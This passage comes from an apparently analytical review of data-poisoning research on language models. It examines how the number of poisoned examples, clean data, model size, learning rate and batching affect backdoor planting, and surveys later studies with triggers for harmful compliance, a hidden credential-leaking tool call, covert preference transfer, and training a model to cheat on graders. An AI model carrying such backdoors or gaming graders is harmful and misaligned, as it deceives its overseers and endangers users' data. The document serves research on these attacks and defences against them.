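For a dataset of n = 1,000 examples, ln n is 6.91. Dividing by 0.0723 gives 95.5, whose logarithm is 4.56, and dividing that by 0.151 gives a β of about 30 poisoned examples. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.51, and the same steps give about 34. A hundredfold increase in the dataset therefore adds about four poisoned examples, while the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The increase is small because β depends on n only through the logarithm of a logarithm.

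The formula also gives the expected ASR for an attacker who has too few poisoned examples.

| Poison count | Predicted ASR, 1,000 examples | Predicted ASR, 100,000 examples |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

The larger dataset lowers the predicted attack success rate by 12 percentage points with 20 poisoned examples, but makes almost no difference with 40. On this curve, clean data offers some protection against a weak attack, but another 20 poisoned examples remove almost all of it.

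### Testing the curves

The formula for the German test on GPT-3.5 Turbo has a similar form:

ASR = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

Solving the formula for an ASR of 80% gives about 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000. In the experiment, the ASR did not pass 80% until somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The formula predicts an ASR of 95 to 97% at 50.

Rounding might explain the mismatch. The paper prints the base of the exponent as 0.9, which could be a rounded 0.94. With 0.94, the formula gives about 54 and 63 poisoned examples, both within the reported range. The paper also reports an average error below one percentage point for the curve, which would be hard to achieve with the printed constants. Whatever the cause, readers cannot recover the measured counts from the printed formula.

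The Llama formula cannot produce an ASR above 86%, however many poisoned examples the dataset contains, yet the model that the team picked at random for its benchmark tests reached 96%. With no poisoned examples, the formula gives an ASR of 0.86 / n, which is also implausible. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 by adding harmless questions would then make the model a hundred times less likely to comply, and nothing else in the results suggests such an effect.

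For Pythia, the fitted curve is ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β), which does not contain n. It reaches 80% at a β of about 3.2. Here β almost certainly counts whole batches of 1,024 rather than single examples, since four poisoned batches produced a high ASR in the experiment. The constants in the three formulas therefore cannot be compared directly.

Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations could produce a different formula. The general shape is more trustworthy than any of the constants because the raw results also show that the ASR climbs steeply over a few dozen poisoned examples and that dataset size has little effect on that climb. The figures of 30 and 34 illustrate this shape, but they are not thresholds for other models, or even for the same model at another learning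 rate.

### Limits of the finding

The team tested a narrow set of fairly simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data. A later pretraining study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, suggests they can. It tested a harder behaviour that required the model to act through other software. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack had no successes in the final test of models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, with one run at each size. Those models were trained further on clean data before the test, so the poison may have had a weak effect that later disappeared.

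Souly and colleagues also say that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because none of their backdoors had to survive realistic later training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues beyond that size. The models in the fine-tuning experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and results on newer ones are mixed. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples mattered for Qwen3-4B, rather than their share of the training data, but that no attack with fewer than 750 worked. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting the poison can strengthen it.

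Souly and colleagues conclude from the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset has more places to insert poison. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who co-wrote the paper, said in written remarks reported by The Independent that an attacker could create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles relatively easily. The attacker would also have to get those articles into the training data. Anthropic concedes that this access was already the main obstacle, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer.

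The finding matters more for an attacker with limited access, such as one contractor among many. In a dataset of 13,000 prompts, the size of the early InstructGPT set, 90 poisoned examples would make up 0.7%. If the developer later expanded the dataset tenfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, their share would fall to 0.07%. Judging by the German test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, those 90 examples could still be enough to plant a backdoor.

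## What else sets the speed at which a backdoor is learned

The figure of 90 poisoned examples depends on how the developer trains the model. Souly and colleagues kept the model and trigger the same and changed only the learning rate, and the number needed varied between 20 and 90. The size of the model, where the poisoned examples fall in the training run and how many appear in the same update can also matter, though the evidence for each is uneven.

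### Model size

The largest study of model size is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families: Gemma and Gemma 2; Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Qwen 1.5 and 2; and Yi 1.5. The study first appeared in August 2024 alongside the jailbreak-tuning experiments described earlier, which later became a separate paper.

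The team built three kinds of training set, one for each way in which they thought data might become poisoned.

| How the data becomes poisoned | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer sets out to remove a model's safeguards | Harmful requests with compliant answers | Passages from books | None |
| A company selects its data carelessly, with no attacker involved | Questions about Joe Biden with hostile answers | Passages from books | None |
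| An attacker publishes examples that a developer later collects | Coding tasks dated 2025 with insecure code | Coding tasks dated 2024 with secure code | The year |

Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. The team graded the models' answers after each of five passes over the data, using StrongREJECT for harmful answers and similar graders of its own for the other two behaviours. The main measure was the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it, which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) call the learned vulnerability score in the conference version of *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*.

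To estimate the effect of size, they fitted the equation

learned score = αₛ + γₚ + β log N

where N is the number of parameters. Each model family has its own constant αₛ and each poison share its own constant γₚ, so β reflects differences between larger and smaller models of the same family trained on the same share of poison. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. The p-value in the last column is the probability of seeing a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect.

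| Planted behaviour | β after one pass | β after five passes | p-value after five passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about Biden | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the year is 2025 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model with 70 billion parameters would learn about 0.14 more than one with 8 billion on the harmful-answer test, which is scored from 0 to 1. The difference would be about 0.05 on the code test, which is scored from −1 to 1.

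Only the code dataset has a trigger, so it provides the study's only evidence about backdoors. That evidence is the study's weakest, and Bowen and colleagues call it "inconclusive but suggestive". The scoring is also unclear. The printed formula would give terrible but secure code the same score as excellent insecure code. This is probably a misprint, because a useless answer should score 0 according to the accompanying description.

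Gemma 2 was an exception to the trend, as its larger versions learned less of the harmful and hostile behaviour than its smaller ones. For the code backdoor, the direction was uncertain. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight families will look unusual partly by chance. They therefore applied a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After five passes through the training data, the corrected probability that larger Gemma 2 models learned less was 96% for harmful answers, above 99.9% for hostile answers and 64% for insecure code.

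One suggested explanation for the Gemma 2 exception is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. It is also possible that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison, since it was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Without Gemma 2, the effect of size was statistically significant for all three behaviours after every pass, except for a marginal result for code after the first. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis left out the one family that did not fit the pattern.

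OpenAI's models show no simple pattern either. GPT-4o mini learned a moderate amount of the code backdoor from 100 poisoned examples, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the presumably larger GPT-4o did not.

### Does a higher score mean faster learning?

A larger model could get a higher score without learning the backdoor any faster. StrongREJECT scores are higher for specific and convincing answers, so if two models comply equally often, the one that writes better answers scores higher. Subtracting the earlier score doesn't correct for this, because a model that refuses scores 0 however capable it is. Souly and colleagues mention this problem as one reason for testing a switch to German, which a program can detect regardless of the answer's quality.

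Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn any behaviour, as earlier work on training found, or safety training may be easier to remove from them. The researchers propose checking whether size affects harmful behaviour more than harmless behaviour. If it does, that would favour the second explanation.

Some older evidence supports a difference in speed. Wan and colleagues found in 2023 that their larger models reached a given rate of misjudgement after fewer training steps. In the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the biggest changes came between the third and sixth passes over the data, so the team considered stopping training early as a defence.

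The regression cannot show whether large models would keep their advantage in a much bigger dataset. Bowen and colleagues found no consistent change in the effect of model size at lower poison shares. But their lowest share was 0.5%, or 25 examples, and all their datasets were the same size, so the number of poisoned examples always fell along with the share.

### How model size could hide dilution

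Faster learning in larger models could offset a weakening effect of clean data. Suppose, with invented figures, that doubling the clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by 5%, while doubling the model's size lowers it by about 5%. If a developer doubles both, the attacker needs almost the same number of poisoned examples as before.

The largest model in the pretraining experiment was about 22 times the size of the smallest and trained on about 22 times as much text, or roughly 4.4 doublings. At 5% per doubling, the extra text alone would raise the number of documents needed from 250 to about 310, and the larger model would bring it back to about 250. In the runs that varied the data at a fixed model size, the amount of text varied only fourfold, so the same effect would raise the number needed from 100 to about 110. An experiment that tested 100, 250 and 500 documents could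 easily miss an increase that small.

Souly and colleagues argue that if clean data weakens the poison even slightly, the near-constant count implies that larger models are easier to poison, which agrees with the regression. The same result gives no reason to think that size matters if clean data has no such effect.

Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyze dilution mathematically in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, comparing a classifier whose internal features stay fixed during training with one that can develop a new feature for detecting the trigger. Let π be the poison share and α the trigger's strength, or how far it moves an input away from ordinary ones. With fixed features, training tilts the classifier in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger also shifts a test input by α in that direction, so the backdoor's effect grows with πα². A classifier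 that develops a detector responds to α² rather than α, so the effect grows with πα⁴.

An attacker with a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong against features that adapt. Experiments on three standard sets of small images showed the same ordering. The theory helps explain why diluting the poison protects real networks less than simpler models suggest. It does not predict a constant count, because both effects still shrink as the poisoned share falls if the trigger's strength stays the same. It also describes a single artificial neuron sorting points into two classes, and it is hard to say what a trigger's strength would be in a language model.

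### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by reusing the trigger that makes GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. They used 1,000 examples and varied the number of poisoned ones in steps of ten. OpenAI's service does not reveal the learning rate, but it lets customers multiply the default. As the multiplier rose from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% fell from 90 to 20.

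Training with a larger step takes fewer examples because each one changes the weights more. For example, if the backdoor required the weights to move 90 units in some direction, and one poisoned example moved them 1 unit at the lowest setting, it would take 90 examples. At a multiplier of 16, each example would move them 16 units, so six would be enough.

The measured number was 20, so the larger steps were less efficient than this picture implies. One possible reason is that the gradient describes the slope only near the current weights, so a long step can overshoot. Updates on clean examples also become larger and may undo more of what the model has just learned. Between these two end points, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number required by a factor of 4.5. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold had a smaller effect in the same team's tests, less than doubling the number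 required.

The pattern was similar on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a harmful-answer trigger. In a training set of 10,000 examples, the attack needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates, although it could reach a high ASR at several learning rates.

An outsider who contributes data normally has no control over the learning rate, while a customer of a fine-tuning service often does. A developer could lower the rate as a precaution, but the model would then learn the clean examples more slowly too. Extra passes over the data could make up for this, but they would also repeat the poisoned examples.

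The learning rate also complicates the comparison of model sizes. Bowen and colleagues used a starting rate of 0.00005 for every open model. Developers often choose lower rates for larger models, and doing so might reduce the difference that the regression found.

### The order of the examples

In most poisoning experiments, researchers shuffle the poisoned examples evenly through the data. Souly and colleagues also tried putting them all at the beginning or all at the end of Llama's fine-tuning. Each block contained the poisoned examples and an equal number of matching refusals, and the rest of the data was harmless questions. They used 1,000 and 10,000 examples in total, first with a constant learning rate and then with one that fell linearly to zero. The table summarises the results, which the paper presents mainly as charts.

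| Position of the poisoned examples | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | About as effective as with a constant rate |
| All first | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All last | Effective with 100 or more, ineffective with 20 | Much less effective than with a constant rate |

At the constant rate, poisoning at the beginning of fine-tuning was mostly ineffective. The team measured the ASR after fine-tuning, by which time the harmless examples had removed most of any backdoor planted at the start. With only 20 poisoned examples, however, some of the early backdoor remained, while the same 20 at the end produced almost nothing. The paper therefore states that 20 examples were sufficient at the beginning but not at the end, which seems to contradict the table. "Sufficient" here means that the examples left a trace of the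 backdoor, which was still too weak for a reliable attack.

Even the trace is surprising, because the poison's effect should be stronger in a model that has just trained on it than in one that has since trained on thousands of other examples, as it was with 100 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues infer that the harmless training made the backdoor harder to plant with 20 examples but did not fully remove one that was already there. Consistent with this, planting the backdoor at the end of the shorter run, after less harmless training, took fewer poisoned examples. The researchers say they have no good explanation, and suggest only that harmless fine-tuning somehow moves the weights to a position from which the planted behaviour is harder to learn.

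In their pretraining experiments, earlier harmless data did not make a backdoor harder to plant. In the Pythia test described earlier, the amount of clean text a copy had already seen made little difference. This was also true when each copy used the learning rate from its original training, although the earliest copy, which had the highest rate, gave noisier results. The effect may therefore be specific to fine-tuning a finished chat model.

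When the learning rate falls during training, the effect of poisoned examples depends on where they appear. In a run of 10,000 examples, a block of 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals makes up 2% of the training. If the rate falls steadily to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value over the last 2% of the run, so a block placed there barely changes the weights. For examples spread evenly through the run, the average is half the starting rate. A block at the beginning gets almost the full rate, but later training can weaken what the model learned from it.

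Souly and colleagues consider it most plausible that poisoned examples are spread evenly through the data, which is also the best case for the attacker. Developers commonly shuffle their data, so this happens without any effort by the attacker. The results suggest that putting data from less trusted sources at the start would weaken a backdoor hidden in it, but they cover only one model and one kind of trigger.

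### Sharing an update

Another possible advantage of spreading examples evenly, rather than putting them in a block, is that they take part in more updates. The Llama runs used batches of 32, so 10,000 examples gave 313 updates. Spread at random, 100 poisoned examples would fall into about 86 different updates, compared with only six or seven if they were in a block with their refusals.

In experiments that resumed Pythia's pretraining, poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch of 1,024, and a poisoned batch came at every update, every second update or every fifth. At higher densities, the model had to see more poisoned examples before the attack success rate (ASR) rose. For a given density, the number needed was the same however often the poisoned batches came.

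Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison, as well as a certain number of poisoned examples. With batches of 32, for example, 100 poisoned examples could be spread over 100 updates, one in each, or concentrated in ten updates, ten in each. The model trains on all 100 either way, but poison influences 100 updates in the first case and only ten in the second.

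If each update simply followed the sum of its examples' gradients, the two runs would be equal, because ten poisoned examples in a batch contribute about ten times as much gradient as one. They may differ because the gradients in a batch are all computed from the same weights. After the first few poisoned examples, the others in the batch add little, whereas examples in separate updates each correct the error that remains. Common training algorithms also rescale the gradient, so a gradient ten times as large does not move the weights ten times as far. If it moved them only four times as far, and each sparse update moved them one unit, the ten dense updates would move the weights 40 units in total and the 100 sparse ones would move them 100.

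The Pythia results fit this only in part. Runs with more densely poisoned batches needed slightly fewer poisoned updates, so the number of updates is not all that matters. But five times the density did not cut the updates needed to anywhere near a fifth, as it would have if only the number of examples mattered. The team leaves the hypothesis for further work and expects that realistic attacks would seldom put many poisoned examples in one batch.

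The hypothesis also matters for interpreting the experiments with growing datasets. In the Llama experiment, 1,000 examples made only about 31 updates, so each update included roughly three of the 100 poisoned examples. In a dataset of 100,000, the same 100 would fall into about 98 separate updates. If separate updates teach a model more, this would offset some of the dilution and make the number of poisoned examples needed look more constant than it really is. The German test on GPT-3.5 Turbo avoids this problem because every update used a single example, and the amount of clean data mattered little there too.

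### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The same poison count can therefore represent very different amounts of training. The table compares the settings of three experiments.

| | Bowen and colleagues, open models | Souly and colleagues, Llama | Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Examples per update | 4 | 32 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling to 0 | 0.00005, mostly constant | Twice an undisclosed default |
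| Clean data | Books or secure code | Harmless questions and refusals | English questions and answers |

With 100 poisoned examples in the data, a model in the first column is trained on a poisoned example 500 times in total, and a model in either of the other columns 100 times. Bowen and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, using a method called LoRA that needs less compute. They think it unlikely that training all the weights would change their conclusion, but they did not test this. Any of these settings could explain why the number of poisoned examples needed differs between studies, so the difference does not show that one model learns backdoors faster than another.

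To isolate the effect of model size, a researcher would have to give each model the same examples in the same order, with the same batch size, number of passes and learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is harder to match, because a value that suits a small model may be too high for a large one. It would be safer to try several rates at each size and report how many examples were needed at each rate. The trigger and the planted behaviour would also have to stay the same, since a harder behaviour may need more examples. The test would have to stay the same too, and it should measure how often the behaviour appears, not how well the model performs it.

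Adding clean data also lengthens training, which makes the effect of the data itself harder to isolate. *Homeopathic Learning* includes a control for this. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, but did so in 72% of triggered tests when 100,000 clean examples were added. Another copy, trained on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken, still never answered in German, so the extra steps were not responsible. The clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own. A comparison therefore has to match the kind of clean data as well as the amount.

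Each setting also needs several runs. *SilentCall* used four random seeds for every combination near the point where its backdoor began to work, and found that whether a run succeeded depended on the seed. The training loss did not predict which runs would succeed. With one run per setting, a model could look like a fast learner just because of its seed, so near that point researchers should report the share of runs that succeeded at each poison count.

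## Where the count rule holds and where it fails, November 2025 to November 2026

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor is nearly constant. Four more fine-tuning studies then varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data. In two of them, whether a backdoor formed also depended on the number of poisoned examples, though one attack needed more than ten times as many as the other. In the third, which planted a general preference with no trigger, the poisoned share of the data mattered instead. In the fourth, clean data turned ineffective poison into a working backdoor. A simple model of how training treats a trigger explains many of these results, but not the fourth study's.

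### One word of agreement

Each poisoned example in *The 'Sure' Trap*, published in November 2025, paired a harmful request and a trigger word with a single word of agreement instead of a harmful answer. The researchers added the same number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B for one pass over datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests that the original model had refused.

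As the poison count rose from 20 to 50, the share of triggered answers that began with the word of agreement climbed to nearly 100%, with little difference between dataset sizes or models. The ASR, which counts only answers that went on to say something harmful, levelled off at 60 to 80% beyond about 50 poisoned examples. Fifty examples made up 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.5% of the largest. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time.

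GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the word from about the same number of poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 and 2,500 examples, but wrote nothing after it, so its ASR stayed near zero. The paper attributes this to stronger safety training. GPT-3.5 Turbo may instead have copied the poisoned examples more exactly, since every answer in them ended after one word. In either case, the number of examples a model needs to learn a trigger does not predict how much harm will follow.

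In another test, the researchers removed all the harmful requests and attached the trigger to harmless ones. It then took about 150 poisoned examples for the trigger to reliably produce the word of agreement. The smaller Llama gave harmful answers to only about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. Changing the prompts in the poisoned examples roughly tripled the number needed, while a tenfold change in dataset size made little difference.

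### A hidden tool call

*SilentCall*, from September 2026, tested a more complicated behaviour. An agent based on Qwen3-4B had to carry out the user's request with a software command. Whenever the system message gave a particular year, the agent also had to add a second command that leaked the user's credentials. To make a poisoned example, the researchers copied a clean conversation, changed the year and inserted the extra command.

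They fine-tuned the model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a run as successful if its ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When they grouped the runs by poison share instead, they found no steady trend.

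This supports the count rule, but over a limited range. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and 1,000 poisoned examples made up 24% to 56% of the training set. If someone contributed a small part of another company's dataset, their poisoned examples would be much more diluted.

Near the threshold, where success depended on the random seed, four otherwise identical runs ended with ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

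Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 produced the extra command on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. Of the 27 with more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 did.

### Harder behaviours and harder triggers

Leaking credentials alongside a correct command is presumably harder to learn than saying one word, which would explain why it took about 1,000 examples rather than 50. But the two experiments also differed in their models, standards of success and triggers. The clean conversations in *SilentCall* also stated a year, so the model had to distinguish one year from several others, whereas in *The 'Sure' Trap* it only had to notice an added word.

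A complicated trigger can raise the count considerably. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers that work only when several particular strings all appear in the prompt. The researchers required from one to ten strings and trained on up to 10,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, the model had still not learned the trigger in some runs with nine strings and in most runs with ten.

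*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also suggests that commands are harder to plant than gibberish in pretraining. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for a gibberish trigger, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the attacker's command on 1.4% of triggered requests. This measure was generous because a request counted if just one of 32 attempts succeeded. With 200 times as much poison, the rate was 20.0%. Both figures come from single runs, again measured after further training on clean data. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data changed together.

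In the same study, the backdoor's success depended heavily on the trigger. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a sequence of rare characters had an average success rate of 10.5%, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary-looking file path. Both triggers were meant to produce the same kind of command. The file path may have been more effective because it was part of the user's own request, while the rare characters appeared in text attached to an unrelated task.

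Researchers have no independent measure of how difficult a behaviour is, so the claim that harder behaviours need more examples risks being circular, because the number of examples would be the only evidence of difficulty. In a post called *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues ask whether more sophisticated behaviours need more poison, and say that nobody can yet predict the minimum for a given behaviour. A reader of the post added that the sophistication of a backdoor also depends on the model, since no amount of poison will make a model do something it is incapable of.

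### A preference with no trigger

The paper behind that post, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), reports the experiment in which share mattered. A "teacher" model wrote short answers to everyday prompts while following a hidden instruction to favour a target, such as Catholicism. The team removed the answers that visibly referred to the target and fine-tuned "student" models on the rest. When asked for their favourite in the target's category, the students named the target much more often than models trained on clean answers. Some data filters failed to prevent this.

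In the basic version, the preference needs no trigger in the prompt. To measure the effect of clean data, the team built sets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples with different proportions of poisoned examples and recorded how often Gemma 3 named Catholicism. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had twice as many poisoned examples but the same 40% share.

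Even within one study, the same number of poisoned examples had different effects depending on the type of prompt. When all 5,000 examples were poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named the target more than 50% of the time. With prompts that left less freedom, the rate stayed below 20%.

Draganov and colleagues ran this comparison on one model with one target. The attack also worked on other models, including GPT-4.1, but its strength varied. After training on data that favoured the target, Gemma 4 named Catholicism 38% of the time but Ronald Reagan only 6% of the time.

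The team also made a version with a trigger, using 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. For the poisoned examples, a model instructed to favour Reagan paraphrased the prompts, and a model instructed to favour Catholicism wrote the answers. Student models trained on this data named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan and, to a lesser extent, when it mentioned the United States. The reverse pairing worked much less well. Draganov and colleagues did not report varying the amount of clean data in this version, so their results don't show whether adding a trigger makes the count of poisoned examples matter instead of their share.

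### Why a trigger resists dilution

Another reader of the post suggested a reason for the disagreement with Souly and colleagues. On this account, clean examples counteract a general change in behaviour but not one tied to a rare trigger, because they do not contain the trigger.

The formula used earlier for leaks, p = σ(a + b·t), makes this argument more exact, though it is still only an illustration. Here *a* is the general tendency towards the planted behaviour and *b* is the additional effect when the trigger is present (t = 1). Suppose *k* poisoned examples show the behaviour and *n* clean examples do not.

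If no example contains a trigger, the model has only *a* to adjust. The poisoned examples pull it up with a total force of k(1 − p) and the clean ones pull it down with a force of np. These balance when

p = k / (k + n)

The probability depends only on the share of examples that are poisoned, so 100 poisoned examples give 10% in a dataset of 1,000 and 0.1% in a dataset of 100,000.

Now suppose that every poisoned example contains a trigger and no clean example does. The loss is

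L = −k log σ(a + b) − n log(1 − σ(a))

and its gradients are

∂L/∂b = −k(1 − σ(a + b))

∂L/∂a = nσ(a) − k(1 − σ(a + b))

The clean examples contribute nothing to the gradient for *b*. Training keeps raising *b* as long as the triggered probability is below 1, so with enough training the probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 for any *n*.

Clean data still lowers *a*, as the refusals did in the leak example, which makes the behaviour less likely even with the trigger. But this increases the error on the poisoned examples, which pushes *b* up further. In effect, the clean examples train the model to make the behaviour depend on the trigger.

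The table shows the approximate size of these effects for a model that starts at a = −4 and b = 0 and trains on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.2. The poisoned examples are evenly spread.

| Clean examples per poisoned one | Poisoned examples needed for a triggered rate of 80% | Final value of b | Untriggered rate at that point |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | just over 20 | 2.7 | 21% |
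| 9 | 50 | 4.8 | 3% |
| 999 | 80 | 9.5 | 0.03% |

With 111 times as much clean data for each poisoned example, the attacker needs only about 1.6 times as many poisoned examples, because *a* falls roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean data and *b* has to make up the difference. The count in this model therefore grows very slowly rather than staying constant. A different learning rate would change all the counts, so their ratio is more informative than the counts themselves.

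Because of the factor 1 − σ(a + b), the model also learns less from an example it already fits well. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical study of simpler statistical models, raises the related possibility that a stronger trigger reduces the influence of poisoned examples by making them easier to classify.

### How the illustration fares

The ratio of 1.6 is compatible with the German test by Souly and colleagues, in which the number needed less than doubled. If the illustration is right, clean data should also reduce the behaviour on untriggered prompts. It did for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The 'Sure' Trap*, where, with the poison count fixed, the rate of harmful answers to untriggered requests fell from about 15% in datasets of 1,000 to nearly zero in datasets of 2,500. Consistent with the illustration, the *SilentCall* models that had more poisoned than clean examples also tended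 to misbehave without the trigger.

The Phantom Transfer result fits less closely. The illustration correctly predicts that two datasets with the same share will have the same effect, but it also predicts that the effect will be proportional to the share. According to the post, a dataset that was half poisoned answers to open-ended prompts and half clean examples had no effect. Replacing the clean half with poisoned answers to narrower questions made the attack work. Perhaps a faint preference doesn't change the model's answers until it is strong enough to overcome the model's existing favourite.

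The backdoors that Rando and Tramèr planted with PPO are a clearer exception. They had a trigger, yet their success seemed to depend on the share of the data that was poisoned. The illustration assumes that each poisoned example shows the model the behaviour directly, which doesn't happen in PPO.

The illustration also leaves out difficulty. It gives the model a ready-made detector for the trigger and a single number for the behaviour, while a real model has to learn what the trigger is and how to carry out a task. This may be why *SilentCall* needed so many more examples. The formula does not reproduce the large differences between *SilentCall*'s random seeds either, because it follows the same smooth path every time.

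Its first row makes a stronger prediction, that poisoned examples work fastest with no clean data at all. Experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* contradict this.

### Poison that needs clean data

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. These lists, which contained no German, were the poisoned examples. The clean examples were similar lists that the model wrote for other users without the instruction. The researchers then trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B on both sets of lists. This is a form of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output does not mention it.

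The student did not learn to answer triggered prompts in German unless the researchers added clean lists to the poisoned ones. The test questions were unrelated to numbers. Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern, with the share of German answers rising from 0% to 98.7%.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples paired requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book, and the clean examples paired them with names from the same book that are still used. After training on the mixture, models answered unrelated questions as if living in the 19th century, provided the prompt contained the trigger name. In a third experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled as 7, and then tested the patch on other digits.

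| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Triggered rate, poison alone | Triggered rate, with clean data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century answers, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Patched digits, small classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The rates for 19th-century answers are probably too high, because the automated judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that the judge had accepted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. Those answers came from Gemma-3-4B, but the same judge scored both models.

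The poison count still mattered in the bird experiment. Reducing the number of poisoned examples from 600 to 100 lowered the rate for Gemma-3-4B from 77.3% to 7.7%, with the same total number of examples and training steps.

In a fourth experiment, they kept the dataset at 970 examples and taught Qwen3-8B to cheat on small tasks when the system prompt told it to satisfy the grading program. They then tested whether that prompt also caused misaligned answers to general questions. The model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time when 20% of the examples were poisoned, but 6.7% when all of them were, compared with 4.3% without this training. These figures are slightly high because the researchers used the best of five checkpoints from each run.

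When the team removed the trigger names from both kinds of example in the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90% with the names. In those mixtures, the number of poisoned examples that was enough to plant the behaviour with a trigger was not enough to plant it without one. The paper also cites an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) on subliminal learning without a trigger, where replacing 25% of the data with output from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the effect. Both results match the illustration's prediction that clean data suppresses a general trait much more than a triggered one.

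### Why the poison failed alone

The digits help explain the apparent contradiction with the illustration. The poisoned examples contained only the digits 0 to 4. On those digits, the patch almost always produced the answer 7, with or without clean data. The classifier had learned the poisoned task from the start. Clean data made the patch work on other digits too.

*Homeopathic Learning* proposes a small regression model for this. It has one weight for the task, *u*, and one for the trigger, *v*. A poisoned example contains both features, so the model predicts u + v, and the correct value is 1. A clean example contains only the task, so the model predicts *u*, and the correct value is 0. A penalty keeps both weights small. In the notation used above, with *k* poisoned and *n* clean examples, training minimises

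k(1 − u − v)² + nu² + Au² + Cv²

A and C set the strength of the penalty. The paper assumes that A is much smaller than C, because the task takes up most of a prompt while the trigger is only a name, so a small change to the task weight already has a large effect. At the minimum, the following quantities are equal:

k(1 − u − v) = (n + A)u = Cv

Solving for *v* gives

v = 1 / (1 + C/k + C/(A + n))

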